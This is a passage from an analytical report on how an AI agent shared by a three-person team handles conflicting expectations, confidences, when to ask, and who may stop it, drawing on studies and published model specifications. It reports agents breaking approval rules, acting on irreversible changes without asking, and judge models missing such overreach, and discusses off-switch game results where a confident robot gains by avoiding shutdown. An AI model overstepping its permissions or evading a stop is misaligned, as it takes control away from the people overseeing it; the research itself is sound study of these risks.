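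Private messages can work well when people go on to talk to one another. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. For each candidate, each member saw four facts that everyone had and two that nobody else had, so a group could reliably find the best candidate only by combining what its members knew. In some groups, a language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives, either in the group chat or in private messages to each person. Without the model, 15 of 46 groups chose correctly, compared with 26 of 46 when its messages were public and 26 of 46 when they were private. Groups without the model shared an average of 1.7 private facts about the best candidate. Groups with public messages shared more, 2.3, but the 1.9 for groups with private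 messages was not a significant improvement. The members still had a shared chat in which to pass on whatever a private message prompted them to say, whereas Ben and Chloe have no such chat while lying in bed on Saturday.

### The case for disclosing by default

The agent already has a duty to warn people whose predictions it has caused. A broader argument says it should normally speak up whenever members' plans conflict:

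1. Members plan around what they think the agent will do, and some of those plans are costly to undo.
2. If their predictions are incompatible, at least one member is planning around a false one.
3. The agent can often see this first, because members have told it things that they haven't told one another.
4. A short message in time would let them change their plans or find a better one together.
5. Anyone who can spare the people they work for a loss, at little cost to anyone, should do so unless there is a stronger reason not to.
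6. So the agent should tell members when their plans depend on incompatible predictions, unless there is a stronger reason not to.

The second premise is just logic, and the first sensibly limits the argument to expectations that someone has planned around. If Ana and Ben expect the agent to run the tests in different orders, and neither has planned anything around the order, the agent doesn't have to tell them.

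The third premise is less secure. It fits Merton's point about making conflicting demands visible, but the agent has to detect the conflict first. If the agent guesses wrong, it may announce a disagreement that doesn't exist, or attribute to Chloe a view she has never held. It is safer for the agent to ask Chloe whether she is counting on there being no release this weekend than to tell the others that she is.

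The fourth premise supports telling people what they need to replan, which may not include anyone's name. The premise also holds when someone has clear authority. If Chloe decides when releases happen, Ana has no say in the timing, but she still needs to call her customer.

Most objections to the argument deny that speaking up costs little.

### Interruptions

Suppose a message takes each of the three team members a minute to read and might save Ben four hours of work. It is worth sending if the chance of saving him that time is more than 1 in 80. But twenty such messages a day would take up an hour of the team's time.

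Language models may be poor judges of when to speak. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) compared them with people deciding whether to step into online discussions. The models were significantly more inclined to step in than the people, who were cautious. In 36 cases, none of the people agreed with the majority of the models.

In *Exploring The Impact Of Proactive Generative AI Agent Roles*, Mukhopadhyay, Salubre and colleagues (2026) observed how interruptions affect teams under time pressure. Six groups of four colleagues had 20 minutes to solve each of three digital escape-room puzzles. The clues were spread across two screens, so people had to share what they saw. Each group worked once without AI, once with a facilitator agent and once with a peer agent. The facilitator summarised the discussion every few minutes, gave time reminders and suggested ways to divide the work. The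 peer offered an idea about the puzzle every three minutes and answered questions in a text chat.

Groups scored highest with the facilitator and lowest with the peer. The difference between the two was significant, but neither score differed significantly from the score without AI. The peer also made the work feel more demanding, and 14 of the 24 participants said it disrupted the group. Even so, participants thought the peer had improved their coordination more than the facilitator had. Most eventually forgot or ignored the facilitator, often because its summaries repeated what they had just said aloud.

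The study had six groups, and its agents differed in several ways at once, so it can't show which feature made the difference. It does suggest that an agent should interrupt only when it has something new to say. Summarizing a conversation everyone has heard rarely tells them anything new, but Ana's promise would be new to Ben.

The peer's text chat also caused a problem like Ben and Chloe's. People used it to ask questions without telling their teammates, who then had to find out what the agent had answered. Seven participants said using the agent made them less involved with the group. A shared agent that answers each person privately can easily leave teammates without information that it later has to give them.

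Better timing helps. Córdova and colleagues built a system that scored each message's likely usefulness from 0 to 100 and sent it only if the score was above 70. If someone wrote before the message went out, the system held it back and reconsidered. A shared agent could use a similar threshold that accounts for what people stand to lose and how soon they must act.

### Embarrassment and hardened positions

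Chloe may not want the whole team to learn that she relied on an imaginary rule. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) notes that people who think they are in a minority tend to keep quiet in groups. Fear of exposure could also make them tell the agent less. The bot in that study added missing arguments to a discussion without anyone having to admit to holding them. Similarly, a shared agent can post, "A reminder that I do release at weekends," which corrects Chloe's mistake without mentioning that she made it.

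A more serious worry is that people will defend their positions once they know that others disagree. The best-known relevant evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested in Britain with 5,734 participants. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It worked as follows:

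1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to select the best ones.
4. The members ranked these, then privately criticised the winner.
5. The system wrote new statements in light of the criticism, and the members voted again.

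In a separate comparison, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had a financial incentive to do well, but they weren't professionals.

Mediation also brought people's views closer together. Agreement, measured as the gap between the share of a group on one side of an issue and the share on the other, grew by about eight percentage points. In another 75 groups, people only read and rated one another's opinions. Agreement didn't change in these groups, so learning that others disagreed didn't drive people further apart. When human mediators' statements beat the machine's, they produced a similar shift, so the benefit may come from mediation rather than from AI.

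The machine's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements, which rose to 36% after the criticism. The main results also held in an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. A follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements. An ordinary chatbot that only summarises a team's views doesn't simulate an election.

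Critics mostly question the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, never said deliberation should aim at consensus. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the participants couldn't talk to one another directly. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can express a settled disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. For a team with a deadline, agreeing on a statement can be a distraction. All three members might endorse "We want reliable releases that respect our customers" without settling whether Ben needs to set an alarm.

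Neither the Habermas Machine study nor the escape-room study tested disagreement about the agent itself. The Habermas Machine's users disagreed about public policy, and the escape-room teams worked on a puzzle. Nobody had made plans that depended on what the AI would do next, so a wrong prediction couldn't waste anyone's plans. Six escape-room participants struggled to work out the peer agent's purpose and abilities, but the researchers didn't compare how teammates understood the agent or tell them where their understandings differed. In a direct test, researchers would teach three people different rules for the same agent, let them commit time or money to plans based on those rules, and count the wasted plans when members are told nothing about their differences, told privately, or told as a group.

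Telling members that they expect different things may work better than similar efforts in politics, because the agent can often settle a disagreement about its own rules by stating them. The evidence from politics is more relevant if members disagree about whether weekend releases are fair to Chloe.

### An agent that steers by choosing what to reveal

The agent can influence the team without saying anything false. The others will lean towards a release if it mentions only that Ana has promised the fix to a customer, and towards waiting if it mentions only that Chloe will be out of reach.

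*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies, with 879 people in total, in which groups of three discussed how to divide real money among charities. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because the discussion felt more inclusive, although participation didn't become more equal. They also trusted the process more under the same conditions in which the facilitators influenced the outcome, so a team's satisfaction with its agent is poor evidence that the agent is neutral.

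An AI mediator doesn't have to steer a group's opinions. Tessler and colleagues found no link between the slant of the Habermas Machine's statements and the direction opinions moved. But a shared agent usually has its own plan, which makes it more like a participant than a mediator.

A fixed format limits the agent's discretion. The agent can state what each member expects, what they have planned based on that expectation and what they would lose if it weren't met, then let each member correct their own entry. It should give any recommendation separately. The agent still chooses when to raise a conflict, so the team should be able to look up the ones it noticed but did not report.

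### Information given in confidence

The agent learns some of the members' expectations through private chats. Suppose Chloe tells it that she will be in the mountains until Monday because her doctor has ordered her to rest. Ana and Ben need to know that she will be away until Monday, but not why.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to decide which part. It defines privacy as information flowing in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, rather than as secrecy. Whether a flow fits those norms depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is passed on.

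If the agent tells Ana and Ben that Chloe is away until Monday, this fits the norms of a team that shares responsibility for a running system. If it also tells them about the doctor, the subject, sender and recipients are the same, but colleagues aren't normally entitled to that kind of information. The terms on which Chloe shared the information also matter. If she asked the agent not to tell anyone that she was away, it could say that nobody is confirmed to watch the system this weekend and ask for a volunteer. Ana and Ben may still guess why, since the team has only three people.

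Nissenbaum favors existing norms by default but allows exceptions if a new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting better. Suppose Ben tells the agent in confidence that the failing test is a sign that the fix could delete customers' files. Ana is about to send that fix to a customer, so the agent should ask Ben to tell her about the danger. If he won't, the agent should warn her without repeating anything else he said.

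The theory is harder to apply where norms are still forming. Ben may think of a private chat with the agent as a notebook, while Ana sees it as a conversation with a colleague and Chloe as an entry in the team's records. They will therefore disagree about what the agent will reveal as well as what it will release. In tests, models that serve several users have leaked one user's private information to another, so telling the agent to be discreet may not be enough. Like a company lawyer giving an *Upjohn* warning, the agent should state its rule before anyone confides in it. It could say, "I'll tell the others anything that affects their plans, but I'll leave out your reasons unless someone could be harmed."

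## Asking, waiting and stopping

Even after Ana, Ben and Chloe learn that they expect different things, someone still has to decide about the fix. If the agent defers, it leaves that decision to a person.

Deferring differs from obeying. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses "obedience" to mean following an order literally. It shows that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that works out what someone wants and acts on it can always do better than one that follows orders. But such a robot does worse if it misunderstands what the person cares about, so the paper suggests that robots should sometimes disobey but err on the side of obedience. If Ana writes "Release it now", an obedient agent does so at once, while a deferential one might first ask whether she knows that Chloe is away, then do what she decides if she has the authority to decide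 it.

An agent can also stop without deferring to anyone. If it runs the tests, files a report that nobody reads and ends its session, the fix stays unreleased and nobody knows there is a decision to make.

Even when people do know, waiting favors some of them over others. On Friday night it gives Ben and Chloe what they expected, but not Ana, and from noon on Saturday it suits only Chloe. If the agent promises to wait until everyone agrees, whoever prefers waiting has little reason to compromise.

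### When to ask

A simple rule compares the cost of a mistake with the cost of a question. The agent should ask when

chance of a wrong choice × cost of undoing it > cost of delay.

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that releasing a fix tonight is wrong, undoing the release would take 10 hours of work, and waiting for an answer would lose the team the equivalent of 1 hour. The expected time spent undoing the release is 0.3 × 10 = 3 hours, which is more than the hour lost by waiting, so the agent should ask. If undoing the release would take only 2 hours, the expected time is 0.6 hours, and the agent should release the fix and announce it. Announcing it helps people spot a mistake early, when it usually takes less work to undo.

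This is a special case of a method from decision theory that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply to language-model agents:

1. Estimate how good the best action is, given what the agent believes now.
2. For each answer the person might give, estimate how good the best action would be after hearing it.
3. Average those estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is. The value of the question is this average minus the estimate from step 1.
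4. Ask the most valuable question if its value exceeds what it costs the person to answer. Otherwise, act.

In the example, acting now has an expected value of −3 hours. A reliable answer would raise that to 0, so the answer is worth 3 hours. Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

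The longer version covers what the simple rule leaves out. Asking Ana whether to release gains nothing if the agent already knows she will say yes. An unreliable answer also helps less than a reliable one. If it would only lower the chance of a wrong choice from 0.3 to 0.25, it saves half an hour on average, which doesn't justify an hour's delay. Some harm, such as a customer's lost files, remains after the agent has undone everything it can, so the agent has to include that harm when it estimates how bad a mistake would be.

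The rule also adds up different people's hours. Ana bears most of the delay, while Chloe might spend the 10 hours repairing the system. If the team requires Chloe's approval, the agent needs it even when the total supports acting without it.

### Conflicting answers and silence

Suppose the agent asks all three members, and Ana says "go", Ben says "wait" and Chloe doesn't reply. The agent has learnt little, because it could have guessed both answers. A better question would have been "Who decides about releases this weekend?" If Ana and Ben both name Chloe, the agent knows whose approval it needs and can look for someone to act in her place. If they name different people, it can take that narrower dispute to their manager, if they have one.

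When the answers conflict on facts, the agent should ask for reasons. Ben may know that the failing test checks payments, which could change Ana's mind. Asking several people takes persistence, though. In meeting-scheduling tests by Yang and colleagues, models sometimes failed to request information they lacked, or settled too early on a time.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model what an agent should do while it waits for an answer. In their setting, several agents share one person who is only sometimes available, the reverse of several people sharing one agent. While its question is pending, an agent can do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or search old records for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds one.

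Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point the agent should stop looking and ask. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the team's old messages name who approves weekend releases, and a search would find such a message 60% of the time if it exists. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the next search has a 17% chance, and after two failures, 8%.

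Wang and colleagues also find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because it can do that work while it waits for the answer. A question to Chloe on Thursday delays nothing because Ben is still finishing the fix, but by Friday night the same question holds up all the remaining work.

Late answers can also be useless. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld part of the instructions for a task and supplied it at a chosen point. In one set of tasks, agents that learnt the missing goal after 10% of the work succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. Agents that learnt it after 30% of the work did so 50% of the time, and those that learnt it after 70% did no better than agents that never learnt it. Supplying missing details about which data to use helped until about halfway through the work. When three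 models from late 2025 could choose when to ask, one never asked, and the other two asked their first question 43% and 50% of the way through on average.

The rule for asking has a flaw: the harder someone is to reach, the more it favors acting without them. If there is a one-in-four chance each hour that Chloe checks her messages, the average wait is 4 hours. If each hour of delay counts as an hour lost, waiting loses more than the 3 hours that a mistake would lose on average, so under the rule the agent should act. This is reasonable if the agent only wants to know what Chloe would prefer, but her absence doesn't give anyone else her authority. If the agent needs her permission, it should look for someone who can approve the release in her place and prepare it to go out as soon as it is approved.

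### The off-switch game

People can also decide after the agent has announced a plan, by stopping it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask why an agent that wants to achieve something would let them. In their game, a robot has a possible action in mind but is unsure how much the action is worth to the person it serves. It has three moves:

- It can act at once, leaving the person no chance to stop it.
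- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait, so that the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 4 points to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −6. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 point on average. If the robot waits, a rational person who knows what the action is worth will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points on average. The robot gains 1.8 points by letting the person stop it, the expected harm that the person prevents.

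Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options. It is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action would turn out good or bad, so uncertainty about what people want makes the robot willing to let them stop it. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting, and it does better by avoiding the off switch if it thinks the person might make a mistake.

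Waiting also makes sense only if the person is a good enough judge. According to the paper, it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone. In the numerical example, if the person decides wrongly a share *e* of the time, waiting is worth 2.8 − 4.6*e*, which is better than acting at once if *e* is below about 39%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of human error.

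When an assistant knows something a person doesn't, even a perfectly rational person may not be the right one to decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes a person who wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code works on. The assistant sometimes does best by acting without waiting for the person's decision.

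A release could work the same way. Suppose the agent knows whether a fix is small or large, Chloe knows whether the system is busy, and all four combinations are equally likely. When the system is quiet, either fix is worth 3 points. When it is busy, a small fix is worth 1 and a large one −5. If the agent always asks "May I release?" without saying more, Chloe refuses whenever the system is busy, and the average result is 1.5. If the agent releases small fixes itself and asks only about large ones, the average rises to 1.75. But the average is also 1.75 if the agent asks about every fix and tells Chloe how large it is. An agent that knows more than the person it asks should normally share that information before it considers bypassing them.

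### Who may stop a shared agent

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the case of a second human to future work. In their game, the robot serves one person, and when that person stops it, it learns that the action is bad for them. If Chloe stops an agent she shares with her team, the agent learns only that the action is bad for Chloe.

A team could use one of three simple rules for stopping the agent: anyone may stop it, only the person who requested the task may, or a majority may. These rules can be compared using the values the three members gave the Friday options earlier. Suppose stopping a Friday release means holding the fix until the test passes, and stopping a Saturday release means waiting until Monday. When the members' values are added together, releasing on Friday is worth 3 points less than holding, and releasing on Saturday is worth 1 point more than waiting.

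If anyone may stop the agent, Ben or Chloe stops the Friday release, and stopping it is best for the team, but Chloe also wrongly stops the Saturday one. If only Ana may stop it, both releases go ahead. Requiring a majority to stop it gives the right result both times, because Ben and Chloe stop the Friday release and only Chloe objects to the Saturday one. But like the median, a majority rule doesn't account for how much Chloe has at stake.

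People also misjudge. Suppose now that all three want the same thing, and each independently makes the wrong call 10% of the time:

| Who may stop a release | Good releases stopped | Harmful releases that go ahead | Good releases stopped, Chloe away | Harmful releases that go ahead, Chloe away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 27.1% | 0.1% | 19% | 1% |
| Only Ana, who requested it | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
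| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 1% | **19%** |

When everyone is watching, requiring two people to agree to stop the agent leads to the fewest mistakes overall. When Chloe is away, Ana and Ben must both notice a harmful release to stop it, and nearly one in five harmful releases gets through. If a good release is worth 4 points, a harmful one loses 60, and 30% of releases are harmful, the two-person rule is worth −0.6 points per release in Chloe's absence, which is worse than never releasing anything. Letting either Ana or Ben stop the agent is worth 2.1. These figures assume that people judge independently. If Ana and Ben both rely on the same misleading summary from the agent, the second person's check adds little.

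People can also abuse each rule in a different way. If anyone may stop the agent, one person can block a colleague's work for weeks or demand favours for letting it continue. If only the requester may stop it, Ana can impose weekend failures on Chloe, who can't prevent them. Under majority rule, two members can impose such failures on the third.

### Should stopping be easier than starting?

A team could let any member pause the agent but require someone with authority to approve a release. The main argument is that a mistaken pause is often easier to correct than a mistaken release. A fix that waits an hour can still go out, but the agent can't always recover files that a bad release deleted. A pause may also need to happen within seconds, before anyone can work out who is in charge. The person with authority still makes the final decision, because they can lift the pause.

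The argument against the unequal rule is that stopping can also do permanent harm. If a bug is already deleting customers' files, more are lost with every hour of delay. Halting an update halfway can leave a system in a worse state than finishing it or never starting. The rule also favours whoever wants things to stay as they are.

These objections count most against pauses that last indefinitely. The team could require a reason for each pause and have the dispute referred immediately to whoever has authority over the task. The agent should first bring the work to a safe state, and it should report the problems the delay is causing. If nobody has authority, the team should agree in advance how long one person's objection can hold up a release. When stopping is clearly more dangerous than continuing, as with the file-deleting bug, the agent should give the two options equal weight or favor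 continuing.

The behaviour of current models gives some support to making agents easier to stop, because an agent that is poor at holding back has more need of people who can stop it. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on things they had to do and things they had to avoid doing. Giving nine models more time to reason cut failures to act by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%.

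But a right to stop the agent protects only people who are watching it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of its coding agent Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns, while experienced users approved more actions automatically and interrupted in about 9%. Those users were watching their own work. Chloe is in the mountains and can't interrupt a release, so she depends on an approval rule or on someone else to act for her.

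### Deferring to whoever bears the harm

When authority is unclear, the agent might defer to the person who would suffer most from a mistake. That person has a strong reason to think carefully and often knows most about what could go wrong. It also seems unfair for Ana to take a risk that could ruin Chloe's weekend.

But Chloe suffers most if the agent wrongly releases the fix, while Ana and her customer suffer most if it wrongly waits. The principle therefore points to different people depending on which mistake the agent considers.

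Someone who bears only the harm may also be too cautious. Suppose a release is worth 10 points to Ana and has a 5% chance of causing a failure that harms Chloe by 20 points. The expected harm is 1 point, so the team gains 9 on average, but Chloe still has a reason to refuse. Ana has the opposite bias, because she would gain from the release even if the chance of failure were 60% and the expected harm to Chloe were 12 points.

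Chloe might agree to the safer release if Ana covered Chloe's next weekend on call. More generally, the person who bears the harm should have a strong say over the *conditions* of a release, such as who is available to undo it, and should have a veto when the harm would be severe. For ordinary risks, a veto would give too much weight to one side.

### How well language models judge when to ask

The most important thing for a shared agent to ask for is often permission. CoworkerBench tests this by giving an agent a job for a simulated day, with language models playing its colleagues. In one task, the agent is a television programming director who has to move an advertiser's show. It must not offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. The best agent in the study, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort, followed this rule in one run and broke it in two. In one of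 the two, it tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

On average, models passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work but 74.9% of those on respecting other people's authority and ownership. Professionals who worked the same simulated days scored lower than the average agent on most kinds of check, although they had to learn about an unfamiliar company under heavy time pressure.

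Asking a second model to check whether the first overstepped may not help much. Barres and colleagues had five models judge completed runs without showing them the checks, and four of the five missed more than half of the failures. Every time the models judged the two bad advertiser runs, they approved of how the agent had handled the day, and one wrote that "the slot is hers to schedule".

Agents also rarely ask when the limits on what they may do are unclear. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, removed different kinds of information from 48 tasks. When they left out the restrictions, agents finished about as many tasks as before, but their compliance with the intended restrictions fell from 98.7% to 4.7%. Agents can hardly follow a rule that nobody told them, so how seldom they asked is more informative than the drop in compliance. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers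 to the questions agents did ask would have raised the success rate by only about 3 percentage points. How often agents asked also depended on the software around the model. With one program, they asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete or unclear instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

Under the rule for asking, an agent should ask more readily when a mistake would be hard to undo. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found almost no sign of this in tasks much like the Friday release. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was small and contained, and in 64.0% when it was irreversible and could spread through a shared system. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent. The study used small or older models and switched off the usual confirmation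 requests, so the figures may overstate the problem for current products.

Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often when it was unclear *which object* to change. They suggest that an unclear object gives the agent a specific question to ask, whereas a general sense of danger doesn't. "Who approves weekend releases?" is also a specific question, so an agent might ask about authority more often if the team lists the approver among the details it must have before starting.

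Agents often ask about the wrong things, so asking more isn't enough. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on planning tasks, where they uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan and 32% to 41% of similar facts that wouldn't. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from early 2026 on database tasks with missing or contradictory instructions. The models solved 86% to 91% of the tasks when given complete information, but 5% to 39% when they had to decide what to ask. Training a smaller model to ask relevant questions improved its questions and its results, including on a type of task it hadn't trained on, so this judgement seems learnable.

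Anthropic reports that, in actual use, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times it stopped on its own, 11% were to get approval or confirmation. These sessions mostly had one user, so they don't show whether it would ask the right member of a team.

Questions also take up people's attention. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured this burden by counting questions and adding a penalty for those that were hard to read or unnecessary. In customer-service tasks, limiting agents to between one and three questions reduced the burden by 36% to 73%, and the agents still earned 86% to 94% of the reward they earned without a limit. How often a model asked didn't predict how much it gained from asking. Zhang and colleagues count a question as valuable only if the answer is missing from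 the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it, and the person asked can supply it. The last condition is easy to overlook in a team, where Ana can say what she wants but can't give Chloe's approval.

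## Published rules for models with several users, and how models do in tests

If Ana, Ben and Chloe have agreed on nothing and the agent doesn't ask, what happens on Friday depends largely on how a company trained the agent's model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents describing how their models should behave. Both companies explain what a model should do when a business and its users want different things, but say much less about users who disagree with each other.

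### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones:

1. Root: rules in the Spec that nobody can override.
2. System: rules that only OpenAI can set, which may vary by product or by the user's age.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds an application on the model.
4. User: instructions from the people who use the application.
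5. Guideline: defaults that the model can drop if the context suggests it.

Ana, Ben and Chloe are all on the fourth level. Within a level, a model should disregard an instruction "superseded by an instruction in a later message at the same level". This makes sense when the same person sends both messages. If Ana asks at six for a release and writes at seven that she would rather wait, she has changed her mind. But if Ben sends the second message, Ana still wants the release. Read literally, the rule lets whoever writes last decide, so Ana can override Ben by writing again at eight, and Chloe has no say because she isn't writing.

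Another rule supports Ana. Before a long task, the model and the user should agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. Only "the original user or developer" can approve a change to the scope, so if Ana set up the release, Ben's message at seven doesn't change it. Under a third rule, a model that is unsure what a user wants should minimise the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause, which suggests holding the fix and asking. These rules rarely conflict when there is only one user, but with three they can require a delay, a release and a question on the same evening. The chain of command has no rule for choosing among users of equal standing.

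It does have a rule for conflicts between root-level principles, which is that the model should do nothing. Applying that rule to conflicts between users would be simple, but it would favour whoever prefers to wait.

The developer can fill the gap with an instruction such as "Chloe decides about weekend releases", since developer messages outrank user messages. The same rule could go in the agreed scope, which OpenAI suggests storing as a structured record, with fields such as the tools the model may use, the latest time it may act and the most it may spend. None of the suggested fields is specifically for an approver, but one would fit under "additional details".

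OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends the chain of command on the grounds that the company shouldn't settle moral questions for everyone. OpenAI would be doing that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society. This is a good reason for a model not to overrule its users, but it is less helpful when users contradict one another, because the model then can't obey one without overruling another.

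### The reorganised version of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers still direct applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the boundaries set by OpenAI and the developer. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", so the rule about later messages presumably still applies.

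Some of the changes matter more for a team than for one person. OpenAI moved the section on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can explicitly override it. A person working alone who did this would mostly risk their own files and accounts, but on a team, Ana could tell the agent not to worry about side effects that would fall on Chloe. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports that Claude Opus, when asked, said it made no practical difference to what users could already do.

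OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out what a user could come to regret, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as the user's actual decision. By the same reasoning, a shared agent that is fairly sure Chloe would agree to a release still doesn't have her approval.

The new version also covers confidences. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The user has mentioned a pregnancy in another conversation, and ChatGPT must leave it out. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model much about difficult cases. This one is easy because the colleagues don't need to know and the person who shared the secret is also giving the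 instruction. It would be harder if Ana asked for the message and Ben had told the agent in confidence that her fix might delete files.

Models don't always follow the published rules, either. OpenAI measured its models' compliance with the Spec at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 recognises that one conversation can have several users. It says that if the operator explains how to prioritise them and what authority each has, Claude should generally follow those instructions. One user might be in charge of a project's design and another of its resources, much as in a large human organisation. An operator could therefore divide authority over Friday's decision by subject rather than by rank.

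This is more than OpenAI's chain of command offers, but it relies on the operator having thought about the problem. If the operator has said nothing and two users of equal standing disagree, the constitution has no specific rule for choosing between them, so Claude has to work out what a sensible organisation would do. The constitution does have a rule for conflicting operator instructions. If one is more permissive and the other more cautious, Claude should follow the more cautious one. Applying that rule to users would usually mean holding the fix, although waiting isn't always the cautious choice.

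Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the gap has widened. Each approach has a drawback for a team with no agreed procedure. A rule that the last message wins is predictable but arbitrary. Good judgement might produce a better decision, but Ana, Ben and Chloe could each expect it to favour them.

### Why the formats assume one user

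A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages. In the Model Spec's definition, each message has a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), which labels its source, along with its content and a few technical fields. No field identifies which user wrote the message.

Yang and colleagues describe three ways to present a conversation between two people and an assistant:

| Format | Roles available | Where the names go |
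|---|---|---|
| Single user | System, user, assistant | Nowhere, since there is only one person |
| Several users, packed together | System, user, assistant | In the text of the user's message |
| Several users, separate | System, user A, user B, assistant | In the roles themselves |

The services they tested didn't offer the third format, so the researchers used the second. In that format, a person's identity is just text. The application sets the role, so a user can't easily pass as the developer. But unless the application adds its own checks, Ana could type a line that looks like an approval from Chloe.

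The standard training methods make the same assumption. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model a prompt *x* and a good reply *y*, and adjust the model to make each word of the reply more likely:

maximise Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎)

There is one prompt and one correct reply, with no separate place for what each person wanted. Developers then often train a scoring model *r* on pairs of replies, where a rater preferred y⁺ to y⁻:

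maximise log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. Suppose two of three raters prefer a reply that holds the fix, and one prefers a reply that releases it. The best fit makes σ(gap) equal to 2/3, which gives a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The third rater's preference only makes the gap smaller than it would have been if all three had preferred holding. The model can't learn from this that holding suits Ben while releasing suits Ana.

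A model may still be able to keep several people apart, because it can use the names in the text and has been trained on many plays, transcripts and email threads.

### Muses-Bench

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, Muses-Bench, to find out. They tested 26 models on three tasks with simulated colleagues, whose jobs ranged from intern to chief executive. In full, the weighted sum that they want an agent to maximise is

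Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), choosing *a* only from the permitted actions.

Here Cᵢ is what person *i* has told the agent privately, and pᵢ is that person's authority.

**Conflicting instructions.** Between two and ten people send requests, each with a numerical authority level. The model must satisfy all the requests that are compatible and follow the person with more authority when they aren't. In one part of the task, it lists which instructions it accepts. The score for this is

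F₁ = 2 × (accepted instructions that are valid) / (all accepted + all valid).

In the other part, the model carries out the instructions, and a program checks simple requirements such as a word limit. Execution accuracy is the share of these requirements that the model meets.

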